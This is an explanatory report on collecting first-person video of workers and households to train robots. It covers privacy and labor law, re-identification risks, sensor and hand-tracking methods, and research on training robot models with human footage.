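Washington's My Health My Data Act covers images of hands, voice recordings and gait patterns if they can be used to identify someone. Selling such data requires a separate signed authorization. Texas requires notice and consent before a company captures biometric identifiers for commercial purposes, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Robot training should have become easier in Texas on January 1, 2026, when the state began exempting the use of biometric data to train AI, unless the system is meant to identify particular people.

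### Blurred faces and recognizable hands

Data is anonymous under the GDPR only if nobody could identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Anonymous footage falls outside the regulation, so the company can keep and sell it without handling requests for erasure. Blurring faces does not meet that standard if people could still be identified from the rest of the picture.

Egocentric video rarely shows the camera wearer's face, but the movement of the picture can identify the wearer. In *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity* (2016), Hoshen and Peleg trained software on the way the image shakes as people walk. From a few seconds of walking, it picked the right wearer out of a small group more than 90% of the time, compared with 3% for a random guess. A laboratory that already had labeled footage of a few dozen wearers could use this method to sort their unlabeled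 clips by wearer.

It is harder to tell whether two videos came from the same wearer when the software has never seen that person before. *Is Sharing of Egocentric Video Giving Away Your Biometric Signature?* (Thapar, Arora and Nigam, 2020) reported an error rate of about 14% on this task, for both missed and false matches. At that rate, a search for one person among Shift's 20,000 recorders would produce about 2,800 false matches. Gait alone would therefore not identify a recorder, but it could shorten the list for someone who also knew the city or had seen the kitchen. The researchers also matched wearers to video of them from an outside camera. Gait matching is less useful on much of Shift's footage because people washing dishes barely walk.

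Newer general-purpose models can infer personal attributes without such specialized training. In *EgoPrivacy* (2025), Li and colleagues tested several kinds of attack and found that these models could recover attributes such as the wearer's gender, race and identity with 70% to 80% accuracy. That range overstates the danger of identification in a large collection, because guessing someone's gender is far easier than finding their name.

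Hands are especially hard to anonymize because the buyer is paying to see them. Afifi's *11K Hands* (2019) assembled about 11,000 photographs of 190 people's hands and showed that a neural network could tell the people apart. Those photographs were well lit, with a plain background, and a hand in soapy water is harder to recognize. But a tattoo, a scar or an unusual ring may be enough for somebody who knows the worker to identify them. Shift could blur tattoos, but blurring the fingers would destroy the data.

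The same conflict affects rooms. Kilic wants as many different homes as possible, but the features that make a kitchen useful as a new example also make it recognizable. A former partner would recognize the apartment at once. A stranger could compare the window view or the tiles with photographs in old rental listings, or read an address on a parcel. Blurring people doesn't disguise their voices, so Shift would have to delete or alter speech separately.

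On this evidence, "face-blurred" would describe the footage better than "anonymized". The risk to any one person is probably small while only a few laboratories hold the recordings and have no reason to look for anyone, but it would rise sharply after a leak or an open release. Buyers can reduce the risk by promising in the contract not to identify people, storing recordings from the same home under random codes, and letting engineers view the raw video only on a controlled server.

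The buyer's legal duties can also differ from the seller's. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute involving the Single Resolution Board, that data can be personal for an organization that can link it to individuals but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to do so. If Shift keeps a list of which home each clip came from, it still has duties under the GDPR after selling the clips. A laboratory that buys them might have none, but only if people can't be identified from the video itself.

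### A visitor asks for deletion

Suppose Lena walks into a friend's kitchen in Munich while the friend is filming herself for Shift. Lena is in view for ten seconds, asks how the friend's knee is after the operation, and then notices the camera. Only the friend accepted Shift's terms, so Shift has no consent from Lena and only a weak case for legitimate interests. The recording of her question also contains health information about the friend.

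At 30 frames a second, Lena appears in 300 frames. If the blurring software detects her face in 99% of them, three frames still show it clearly, and one is enough to identify her. A human reviewer might catch the missed frames, as might software that carries the blur across from neighboring frames.

A week later Lena asks Shift to delete the clip. Shift has to find it first. She can give the date, the time and the friend's name, which should lead to the upload without Shift asking for a photograph of her face. Strong anonymization can make deletion harder. If Shift has destroyed every link between uploads and homes, it may be unable to find the clip, and the GDPR doesn't require it to collect extra data just to identify people.

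If Shift finds the clip, it has to delete the original and the blurred copy, and anything derived from them that still relates to Lena. Backups may take longer. If Shift has sold the clip to two laboratories, it has to tell both about the deletion, which is practical only if every clip has a permanent number and the contracts require buyers to remove a clip by a deadline. Shift also has to tell Lena who the buyers are if she asks.

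One of the laboratories has already trained a model on 100,000 hours of video that included Lena's ten-second clip, or one part in 36 million. Retraining the model without the clip would be expensive and change almost nothing. A model that outputs robot movements is also unlikely to reproduce her face, although one that generates video might. European data protection authorities decided in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that whether it counts as anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Lena can probably get her clip removed from future training runs, but she is unlikely to get the existing model withdrawn.

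If the same thing happened in New York and the GDPR did not apply, Lena would have much less legal protection. The recording would be legal because her friend took part in the conversation, and Lena has no contract with Shift. She could ask the company to delete the clip as a courtesy. In both cities, it would have been far easier for her friend to delete the clip before uploading it.

### Cameras on a production line

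Consent is harder to rely on in a factory, because employees who depend on their wages may not feel free to refuse. German data protection law considers this dependence when judging whether an employee's consent is voluntary. Consent is more likely to count as voluntary if the employee gains something from it or shares the employer's aim. A bonus for wearing the camera would help, as would an equivalent job at the same pay for anyone who declines. An employer would struggle to argue that employees share its aim if they expect the robot to replace them.

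In many German factories the employer also has to negotiate with the works council, which employees elect to represent them. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behavior or performance. German courts have long applied this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. That includes a head camera used only to train a robot, because its footage shows when a worker pauses and how long each part takes. Egolab's "efficiency reports" from Indian garment factories show that footage for robots can easily be used to assess efficiency too.

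If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. A council can also ask a labor court to stop an employer who starts recording without its agreement. This affects Atlas from the first visit because microagi's engineers record the process during the initial scoping study, according to redalpine. A customer with a works council therefore needs an agreement before it knows whether a robot could do the job.

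A good agreement would ban using footage to assess or discipline anyone. It would let workers pause the camera, keep it out of break areas and set a date for deleting the raw video. It also has to protect colleagues who walk past, for example by requiring the recording area to be marked on the floor. The robot has its own cameras, and microagi uses factory data to refine its models after installation, so the agreement should cover those recordings too. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such agreements must fully comply with the GDPR, so a works council cannot waive an employee's right to information or erasure.

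### Who owns the recordings and the tuned model

Kilic's promise that customers keep ownership of their data and models depends on the contract, because German law doesn't recognize ownership of data as it does ownership of a machine. Trade secret law adds some protection if the factory takes reasonable steps to keep the recordings confidential. Neither the contract nor trade secret law overrides the rights of the employees on camera, who can object or request erasure even if the video is the factory's property under the contract.

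The contract also affects microagi's duties. If microagi uses the recordings only on the customer's instructions, it is a "processor" under the GDPR and the factory remains responsible for the legal basis. If it uses them to improve a model for other customers, it becomes responsible itself and needs its own legal basis. Nussbaum, the chief technology officer, told SiliconANGLE that the system learns from a customer's operations and "feeds that back into the next run". He said this puts the customer further ahead of its competitors, which suggests that the next run is for the same customer. But redalpine expects each deployment to make the next one cheaper, which is harder to explain if nothing passes from one factory to another. The contract should therefore cover the video, the hand movements extracted from it and the model settings learned from it.

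A customer may own only part of a tuned model. Fine-tuning often leaves most of the original network unchanged and adds a small set of new numbers. If a laboratory's model has three billion numbers and fine-tuning adds 30 million, the customer could own those 30 million and still need a license for the rest to run them. microagi also rents out the complete system, so a customer that stops renting may lose the robot and access to the model at the same time. To switch suppliers, the customer would need the recordings, the adapted model and permission to keep using the original.

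Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given businesses that own or lease connected machines a right to the data those machines generate, which should include usable raw data from a leased robot. Manufacturers must also build access to that data into machines that go on sale after September 12, 2026. The right doesn't cover models trained on the data.

Kilic told Tech.eu that microagi wants to process data in Europe "whenever possible", partly to reassure manufacturers. Doing so helps with GDPR compliance, but microagi runs its training on Google Cloud, and US authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it controls even if the servers are in Germany. A manufacturer worried about this could encrypt its stored recordings and hold the keys itself. But the training software must decrypt the video to use it, so the manufacturer may have to avoid filming its most sensitive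 production steps or keep that footage on its own computers.

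## Recording the work and turning video into robot motions

How accurately software can estimate the positions of a worker's hands from video depends heavily on what equipment the worker wore.

### Cameras, gloves and other sensors

microagi builds its own recording equipment. redalpine lists the versions in order: a rig worn at the hip, headsets with several cameras, camera glasses, and gloves that record force as well as movement. It thinks the gloves may have been the first such setup in Europe. Shift's cleaners in New York wore cameras on caps. redalpine doesn't explain the changes of design, but comfort was probably one reason. Garment workers in India kept taking off headsets that grew hot, and most people will tolerate glasses for longer.

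An ordinary color camera shows which objects the worker handles and roughly how the hands move, but it doesn't measure distance. A hand that is 10% larger and 10% further away than another looks the same in the picture. If a hand is 50 cm from the camera and the software misjudges its size by 10%, the software places it about 5 cm too near or too far.

Depth cameras remove most of this ambiguity. Many of them use two lenses a few centimeters apart and measure how far an object shifts between the two pictures. The distance is

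*Z* = *f* *b* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *b* is the gap between the lenses and *d* is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels and a gap of 5 cm, a hand at 50 cm shifts by 60 pixels. An error of half a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 4 mm. At two meters the same error would be almost 7 cm, so this kind of depth camera is much better at measuring hands than rooms. Meta's Aria Gen 2 research glasses compute depth from overlapping cameras in this way. ActTrace, a small collection of recordings from Chinese homes, uses the laser scanner in a head-mounted iPhone instead.

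Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation. In Humaid's *EgoViz-120*, a 2026 collection, they take about 200 readings a second, while the cameras take 30 pictures. The sensors keep working in the dark and during fast movements, but they cannot replace a camera because small errors build up when their readings are used to calculate position. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 meters per second squared, about half a percent of gravity, puts the calculated position off by 2.5 cm after one second and 2.5 meters after ten.

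Wrist cameras show the fingers from close up when the back of the hand blocks the head camera's view. *TouchScale* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a head-mounted depth camera and a pair of touch-sensing gloves. Each glove has 880 sensing points, less than 2 mm apart, which measure how hard the hand presses against a surface.

The glove that Yin, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe in *OSMO* has only 12 sensors, but they also measure sideways force, such as the pull of a heavy bag against the fingers. Most hand-tracking software was trained on pictures of bare hands, so the team covered the electronics with beige fabric. Sensor gloves can also get in the way of work such as washing dishes.

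Some collections estimate force without gloves. Voxel51's *Egocentric RGB-D + EMG/Force* includes muscle activity readings from wristbands and a force in newtons for each finger. But software estimates those forces from hand pose and depth, so they are not an independent check on what the camera shows.

### MicroAGI00 and other collections

MicroAGI (2025) released a sample of its recordings, MicroAGI00, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. It has about one million color frames, each with a matching depth image. The color video is 1920 by 1080 pixels and runs at 30 frames a second, so the sample lasts about 9.3 hours. People filmed it in homes in Europe and Asia while doing household tasks similar to those in BEHAVIOR, a Stanford test for household robots. The depth images use lossless compression, which preserves the distances around the edges of a finger that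 ordinary video compression would blur.

The sample is mostly raw recordings, with motion readings where available and no complete set of labels. MicroAGI offered to supply 3D hand positions, body poses and camera paths on request, usually within two weeks. Outsiders can therefore use the sample to judge the company's cameras, but not its hand tracking. Before placing a large order, a laboratory could ask for processed versions of a few MicroAGI00 clips and compare them with the output of free software.

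Nine hours is also a tiny part of what the company says it has. In a job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Robot Learning, Dexterous Manipulation)* (2026), microagi mentions "millions of hours" of skilled manual work and claims that nobody collects more. Shift's payments in the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year probably bought fewer than a million hours, so millions of hours would imply rapid growth or other large sources. In the same advertisement, microagi describes what a robot can learn from the footage as an "open research question".

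The best-known factory footage comes from Build AI, another data company. Its Egocentric-10K has 10,000 hours from 2,153 workers, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*. The footage has the same resolution as MicroAGI00 but no depth. Its successor, *Egocentric-100K*, is ten times as long, but its resolution is only 456 by 256 pixels. An hour of it takes up a quarter of a gigabyte, compared with about 57 gigabytes for an hour of EgoViz-120, which has three cameras, depth and motion readings. At EgoViz-120's rate, 100,000 hours would fill 5.7 million gigabytes, which helps explain why the largest collections have the plainest recordings.

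Build AI also published a test of how often hands are visible. According to Voxel51's *Dataset Card for Egocentric_10K_Evaluation*, annotators counted the hands in each sample frame from the factory footage and two older collections, Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS, and noted whether the hands were handling something. Factory footage should do well on this test because people at a workbench keep their hands in front of them. The test is a useful first filter, but a frame can show both hands and still be too blurred to locate a fingertip.

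Several collections from 2026 include more than video. EgoViz-120 shows cleaners and kitchen staff during ordinary shifts, although nearly half of it is mopping. Lightwheel's *EgoDemo* is a 50-hour sample of a planned 100,000-hour collection with 3D positions for 21 points on each hand. TouchScale has the richest sensor data of the three but only about 20 participants, who average roughly 25 hours each.

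| Collection | Hours | Setting | Signals besides head-camera video | Hand positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroAGI00 | About 9 | Homes | Depth, some motion readings | On request |
| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | Factories | None | No |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Factories | None | No |
| EgoViz-120 | 120 | Cleaning and kitchen jobs | Depth, wrist video, motion | Yes |
| TouchScale | 500 | Mainly laboratories, kitchens and workbenches | Depth, wrist video, touch | No |
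| EgoSuite-Open100K (Lightwheel) | 100,000 planned | Many tasks and scenes | Wrist data for 10,000 hours | Yes |

### Locating the hands in the room

Processing starts with putting all the sensors on one clock. In *Ego2Real* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the camera takes 30 pictures a second and the gloves take 125 readings. The software matches each picture with the nearest glove reading, which is at most 4 milliseconds away. A constant delay between devices causes larger errors. In the recordings that Voxel51 converted, the muscle signals ran 80 milliseconds ahead of the video until the publisher corrected them. A hand moving at half a meter per second travels 4 cm in that time, so the muscle signals would show the hand gripping a cup that it had not yet reached in the video.

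The software then has to work out how the camera moved. It follows fixed features, such as the corner of a cupboard, from frame to frame and uses the motion sensors to estimate movement between frames. Engineers call this SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) because the software maps the room while locating the camera in it. Footage from a head-mounted camera needs this step because heads rarely stay still. If a worker rests a hand on the counter 50 cm away and turns her head by 10 degrees, the hand moves almost 9 cm relative to the camera. Without a correction, a robot would learn to move its hand when it should keep it still.

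Programs such as HaMeR estimate a hand's three-dimensional pose from a single picture, typically as 21 points, with one at the wrist and four on each finger and the thumb. Their estimates of the hand's size and distance can be wrong because one picture gives them too little information. Yin and colleagues therefore measured depth with two infrared cameras, shifted the estimated hand to match the measurement and smoothed its path over time. Bao and colleagues estimated the size of the demonstrator's hands once, in a frame with good depth readings, and kept it fixed.

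The hand's position is still relative to the camera. To express it relative to the room, the software computes

*p*_world = *R* *p*_camera + *t*

where *p*_camera is a point as measured from the camera, *R* is a matrix that describes which way the camera faces and *t* is the camera's position in the room.

For example, a camera 1.50 meters above the floor points straight down and locates a fingertip 10 cm to its right, 5 cm below the center of the picture and 50 cm away, so *p*_camera is (0.10, 0.05, 0.50). For this camera, *R* reverses the signs of the second and third numbers, which gives (0.10, −0.05, −0.50). Adding *t*, which is (0, 0, 1.50), gives (0.10, −0.05, 1.00), so the fingertip is one meter above the floor. If the worker straightens up by 10 cm and leaves the finger on the counter, the measured distance grows to 0.60 and the camera's height to 1.60, so the fingertip's calculated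 height stays at 1.00.

Any error in *R* carries over to the estimated position of the hand. If the estimated direction of the camera is wrong by one degree, the estimate for a hand 50 cm away is off by about 9 mm. Both Yin's and Bao's teams avoided this problem by mounting the camera on a support, so their results leave out a source of error that footage from a cleaner's cap would have.

### Fitting the motion to a robot hand

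Retargeting software looks for the robot joint angles that bring the robot's fingertips as close as possible to the human ones. For each frame it chooses the angles *q* that minimize

Σ ‖*x*ᵢ(*q*) − *h*ᵢ‖² + λ ‖*q* − *q*_previous‖²

where *h*ᵢ is the position of human fingertip *i* and *x*ᵢ(*q*) is where the matching robot fingertip would be with joint angles *q*. The second term penalizes large changes from the previous frame, and λ sets how much smoothness counts against accuracy. The software also has to respect the limits of each joint and prevent the robot from hitting itself.

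An exact match is usually impossible. Yin's team used a robot hand with six controllable joints, but it takes 15 numbers to describe where five fingertips are relative to the wrist. The hand was close to human size, so the software didn't have to scale the human fingertip positions. If a frame would have caused a collision or moved the wrist too fast, the robot repeated its previous pose. The engineers had to switch off the collision check between the fingertips and the table because the robot was supposed to wipe the table and the estimated hand positions were noisy.

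The conversion is cruder for a two-fingered gripper. The software can place the gripper midway between the person's thumb and index finger and open it by the distance between them. That works for picking up a cup, but not for rolling a screw between the fingertips. A gripper that opens to 8 cm cannot copy a grasp around a 10 cm jar, so the software has to find another grip, perhaps on the rim, or discard the clip.

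If a robot finger stops 5 mm short of a bottle, the error in the fingertip-matching formula is small, but the bottle falls. Bao's team therefore tried to preserve the distances and directions between points on the hand and points on the object. The robot then practiced in simulation, where it could depart slightly from the human motion and scored higher for moving the object as the person had.

### Cutting, labeling and rejecting clips

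A robot model needs an instruction with each movement, so a person or a program must divide the video into actions and describe them. Actions have no standard length. ActTrace has 170 labeled actions in 14.5 minutes, or one every five seconds. Voxel51's recordings have one about every 19 seconds, such as "restock paper rolls". At ActTrace's rate, an hour of footage needs about 700 labels. Checking them at 15 seconds each would take a reviewer nearly three hours and, at $20 an hour, cost about three times as much as Shift pays for the filming.

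Many companies therefore leave the labeling to an AI model. No human checked the labels in EgoViz-120, and Humaid warns buyers to expect near-duplicates such as "mop" and "mopping". Duplicates are easy to merge, but a label that starts two seconds late is worse because it teaches the network to reach for a cup when the instruction is to put it down. *Gen EgoData* files each recording under a fixed hierarchy of domain, scenario, task and skill, for example "fold_clothes", which can help with searching. TouchScale's participants got written task descriptions in advance, so each recording had an instruction from the start. That saves labeling but makes the recorded work somewhat less spontaneous than ordinary work.

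Software also has to reject bad recordings. MicroAGI checks for missing frames, blur, poor exposure, implausible depth readings and gaps in the motion data. It rates each sequence, so a buyer can train on clean recordings only or include rougher ones to prepare a robot for poor conditions.

Recordings from several sensors can also be used to check each other. In TouchScale, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash model first used the wrist video, without the glove readings, to list when each hand held something. Li and colleagues discarded the recording if a whole glove had registered nothing during a visible grasp. A person reviewed it if only one finger had registered nothing, because a finger can look as if it is touching an object when it is not.

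Hands disappear from view when a mechanic reaches behind an engine or a cleaner scrubs inside an oven. If a company's filters reject every such clip, the company ends up with many recordings of people picking up cups from clear tables and few of the awkward jobs that are hardest to automate. It would do better to mark the unreliable frames and use the rest of each clip.

### Following one hour through the software

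An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames. With 21 points on each of two hands, the tracker has to estimate about 4.5 million positions. If it fails in 5% of the frames, it loses 5,400, or three minutes of video. Single missing frames hardly matter, because the software can fill a gap of a fifteenth of a second from the frames on either side. But if the three minutes are consecutive and the worker spends them rinsing a pan, the robot gets no example of rinsing.

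The remaining positions contain errors too. A camera with focal length *f* turns an error of *e* pixels at distance *Z* into a sideways error of

*e* *Z* / *f*

An error of 5 pixels, at a distance of 0.5 meters and with a focal length of 600 pixels, becomes a sideways position error of about 4 mm. That is harmless when wiping a table with a 10 cm sponge, but a plug with half a millimeter of clearance would miss its socket. Even in wiping, an error in height matters more than one along the table, because a thin cloth 4 mm above the surface would not clean it.

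Random hand-tracking errors partly cancel when a robot learns from many recordings. The average of 25 independent errors of 4 mm, for example, would typically be about 0.8 mm. But if the software always overestimates hand size, every recording is wrong in the same direction and more footage does not help. A robot can also use its own cameras or a force sensor to correct the last few millimeters, so poor hand tracking makes an insertion harder to learn but not impossible.

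Egocentric-100K has a focal length of only about 138 pixels, so a 5-pixel tracking error near the center of the image corresponds to about 18 mm at a distance of half a meter. Trackers may be off by fewer pixels on a smaller image, but even one pixel is 3.6 mm. The footage can show that a worker picks up the housing before the screw, but it is much less suitable for teaching a robot how to start threading the screw.

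### How hidden fingers, blur and drift show up

When an object blocks the view of a finger, most trackers fill in a plausible position, which can look convincing in a preview even when it is wrong. Yin and colleagues found that tracking became much less accurate when fingertips were hidden, which happened often in common tasks. Typical signs of an error are a finger that passes through a solid object, a gap between the hand and a cup it has already lifted, or a hidden finger that flickers between two poses. Bao's team found gaps and misplaced contacts even with bare hands and a depth camera. Wrist cameras help if they have a clear view, and gloves can register contact that no camera shows.

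Motion blur is worst when the light is dim and the hand is moving fast. In an exposure of one sixtieth of a second, a hand moving at one meter per second travels 17 mm, which smears it over 20 pixels at the distance and focal length used above. The estimated points then jump about or disappear just when the hand is fastest. Software that fills the gap with a straight line turns a quick flick of the wrist into a smooth glide. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but needs more light. A motion sensor worn on the wrist still records the flick.

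Small errors in the camera's path gradually add up to drift. When a worker walks around a kitchen and returns to the sink, the map may show a second sink 10 cm from the first. If the software recognizes the place and corrects the error, the hand seems to jump 10 cm in a single frame, an apparent speed of three meters per second. Without a correction, a hand resting on the counter appears to slide.

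Drift matters little for short actions. Drift that reaches 10 cm over ten minutes amounts to less than 1 mm during a five-second grasp. It matters more for a robot that has to carry a pot from the stove to the sink, because the distance between the two is wrong. Engineers can detect drift by checking whether walls and counters stay in place throughout the recording.

### Learning from video without hand poses

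Some researchers avoid hand tracking. In one approach, a network compares two frames a fraction of a second apart and compresses the difference into a short list of numbers. A second network must reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the list, which is possible only if the list describes what changed, ideally the movement of the hand. A robot model then learns to predict such lists from a picture and an instruction, and learns from a smaller set of robot recordings which joint movements correspond to them.

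This approach can use old videos and footage in which no tracker can follow the hands. But when a worker turns her head, almost every pixel changes, so the list may mostly describe head movements. Other methods track the object. They predict the path of a mug's handle, for example, and leave the robot to work out how to move the mug along it. Yin's team considers learned representations of skills good at capturing the general course of a task but weak at fine control, for which the robot needs its own data.

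TouchScale has the best recent result for training without retargeting. Li's team trained an existing robot model on the 500 hours of human recordings to predict changes in touch, without giving it the positions of the human hands. They then fine-tuned it on 50 teleoperated demonstrations for each of four tasks, including wiping a whiteboard and moving a test tube. The robot succeeded in 46 of 80 attempts, compared with 18 of 80 for the same model without the human recordings. Both versions needed teleoperated demonstrations.

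### Whether a robot can learn dexterity without touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies such as Tesla and Figure are making an expensive mistake by training humanoids on video of people's hands. "Collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data," he writes. Brooks has built robots for decades, but he also runs a company that sells wheeled robots to warehouses and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

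Brooks argues that machine learning's successes in speech, images and text built on technology that already captured the essential signal. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and writing had turned language into symbols. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so a network that learns only from video never receives the signal that people use to control their grip.

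Brooks illustrates how much people rely on touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed, she needed four times as long, although she could see the match and still had feeling in the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

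The experiment is good evidence that touch makes a hand faster and more reliable, but weaker evidence about training data. The woman had learned the skill with full sensation, and she did eventually light the match. Her case resembles that of a robot that trained on recordings of touch but has no touch sensors.

Bao and colleagues tested almost exactly that. A person wearing gloves passed a bottle from one hand to the other and rotated a box with both hands. The software used the gloves' touch readings to correct the estimated finger positions and to reward the robot in simulation for touching the object in the same places. The real robot had no touch sensing when it ran, and it succeeded in 12 of 15 bottle attempts and all 15 box attempts. Without the correction to the finger positions, it succeeded in 2 bottle attempts and no box attempts. A version trained on video of bare hands, with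 no touch data to correct the motions, succeeded in 1 bottle attempt and 4 box attempts.

Touch helped at different stages in the two tasks. For the box, correcting the finger positions was enough. For the bottle, a robot with corrected positions but no reward for touching the right places succeeded only twice, although it had been perfect in simulation. The differences are large, but they come from two rigid objects with known shapes, and a camera system supplied the object's position. The experiment supports Brooks's view of what to record more than it supports his doubts about what today's robots can do.

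Touch showed a smaller advantage in the wiping experiment by Yin and colleagues. They trained a robot on about two hours of human demonstrations and no robot data, then had it wipe marks from a whiteboard while wearing the same type of glove. It erased an average of 72% of the marks with touch and 56% without. (The researchers call this average a success rate.) The 16-point gap could be due to chance, since there were only 12 runs each and the results varied widely. The failures are more informative, because the robot without touch often pressed too lightly or lost the sponge, and the robot with touch did not.

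TouchScale doesn't settle the question either. Its robots had touch sensors whether or not they were trained on the human recordings, and Li's team did not train a version on the same 500 hours of video with the touch data removed. The improvement could therefore come partly from the video.

Video alone is already enough for some jobs. Yin's team points to several earlier systems that learned from hand movements in video and then worked on real robots. Brooks himself quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who explains that robots can fold towels without touch because a simple pinch is enough, an error of one to three centimeters does no harm, and a camera can show whether the grip worked. Wiping a table and sorting large parts are similar. Seating a connector or tightening a thread is different because the part may look the same whether or not it is secure. Brooks is probably right about such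 jobs, which are common in factories.

microagi's gloves suggest that it takes the objection seriously, but redalpine doesn't say how much of Alexandria includes touch readings. The company might not need gloves on every worker. *Ego2Contact* (2026) trained software on video with matching glove readings and then used it to estimate touch from video alone. In simulation, robots with estimated touch did better than robots without any and recovered part of the benefit of real sensors. The estimates are still rough. When Li's team trained a similar system on all of TouchScale and tested it on recordings from an unfamiliar glove, the overlap between the predicted and measured contact areas was only 38% of their combined area.

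## Training a general robot model on human footage

Several laboratories have found that training a robot model on recordings of people can make it better at handling objects. The improvements ranged from about five percentage points to more than a doubling of the score. In most of these experiments the model also trained on data from real robots, and none tested whether footage of housework prepares a robot for factory work.

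### Predicting the next second of movement

A model running on a real robot receives the positions of the joints as well as images and an instruction. It predicts movement in chunks, often about a second long, because predicting one tiny step at a time tends to make the motion jerky. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used chunks of 32 steps. Each step has 108 numbers, which give the position and orientation of both wrists and all ten fingertips, so a chunk has 3,456 numbers.

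Most teams describe the wrist's movement relative to its current position, for example "5 cm forward and 2 cm down". A hand and a gripper can both make that movement, wherever the table is.

The simple squared-error loss for imitation learning has a weakness when a task allows more than one good movement. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the loss is smallest for a movement through the middle, which knocks the cup over. Most recent projects therefore use a method called flow matching. The training software blends a recorded chunk *A* with random noise ε and trains the network to output the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. The common version minimizes the average of

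‖*v*(*A*_τ, *o*, *l*) − (*A* − ε)‖², where *A*_τ = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

Here *o* is the observation, *l* is the instruction, *v* is the network's output, and τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the blend is real movement.

Suppose the recorded wrist moved 10 cm to the right, the noise is −2 cm and τ is 0.5. The network receives the blend, 4 cm, and the correct output is 12 cm, the distance from −2 to 10. If it outputs 9 cm, the squared error is 9. On the robot, the software starts from random numbers and uses the network's outputs to turn them into a movement in several small steps. Different starting numbers can produce movements that pass the cup on different sides, but they rarely produce one that goes through it.

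### Mixing people and robots in one training run

Human recordings lack some of the numbers a robot needs. A video of a hand contains no robot joint angles, so *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, gave the network a placeholder for them. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) left the gripper's opening out of the human data because it is hard to estimate from a hand that is holding something. The model, built at Physical Intelligence, learned it from robots alone.

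The proportions matter because human recordings usually outnumber robot ones. With 28 hours of human video and 2 hours of robot data, random selection would make 93% of the examples human, and the network would mostly learn to predict human hands. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, drew equal numbers of examples from each source, which amounts to minimizing

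*L* = *L*_robot + *L*_human

where each term is the average loss on one kind of recording. With the hours above, the network would see each robot example 14 times as often as each human one. Kareer's team also used an even split, while Yuan's team drew 75% of its examples from people.

### The main training recipes

Early projects used human video only to improve a robot's vision. In 2024, EgoMimic trained a single network on the movements of both people and robots. According to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), EgoMimic's developers recorded people with Meta's Aria glasses and chose a low-cost robot arm that moved as much like a human arm as possible. Newer projects use far more footage or match the robot to the human far less carefully.

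One method, used by Zheng's team, is to train on human video first and on robot data afterwards. The human video provides variety, and the network learns how a particular robot moves in the later stages.

Joint training mixes human video and robot recordings from the start, and developers can still fine-tune the result. *Ego Guidance* (2026) found that a model trained on egocentric video and a wider range of robot recordings, then fine-tuned on the test tasks alone, generalized consistently better than one trained in a single stage on egocentric video and robot recordings of the test tasks. The researchers suspect that the one-stage model overfitted, nearly memorizing the few robot recordings.

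A third option is a world-action model, which predicts future video frames as well as movements. It can learn from footage in which no software can locate the hands, because the video still shows how objects move, such as how a cup falls. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduced DreamZero, a world-action model that adapted to a new robot with only 30 minutes of recordings from that robot.

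*Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unlabeled human video contributes. Without it, the paper's model succeeded in 3.15% of simulated attempts on RoboDojo, a difficult benchmark. Training on 15,000 hours of video without hand-position labels raised the rate to 9.45%, and also letting the network use its predicted future frames to choose movements raised it to 14.35%.

OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scores higher on the same benchmark, at 22.48%. Its advantage comes from tasks that require memory, open-ended instructions or adapting to new conditions. On precision tasks it scores 4%, compared with 22.25% for Sun's model. Training on footage of people therefore seems to improve a model's handling of objects in a way that general-purpose training does not.

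Yuan's team compared world-action models with vision-language-action models. The world-action models made smaller errors when there was little human video, while the vision-language-action models gained more from additional video.

### NVIDIA's test with 20,854 hours

Zheng and colleagues used 256 NVIDIA GB200 processors to train a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, workshops and other places. Software had estimated the hand positions in most of the footage, with considerable noise, and mapped them onto a robot hand with 22 joints.

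The robot was a Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled humanoid with two such hands. It had to roll up a shirt, separate a card from a deck and sort it, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap, and transfer liquid with a syringe. The team fine-tuned the model on 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task, except the shirt task, which had 20. They trained two copies of each version and gave each copy ten trials on most tasks.

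The average score rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 after 20,000. The score counts partial progress, so 0.71 does not mean that the robot finished 71% of its attempts. Picking up the syringe, for example, earned 0.1, and drawing liquid earned another 0.2.

The finger data made a large difference. A version that learned only wrist movements from the human video did poorly on every task, often because it gripped a tool too weakly or closed the hand too early.

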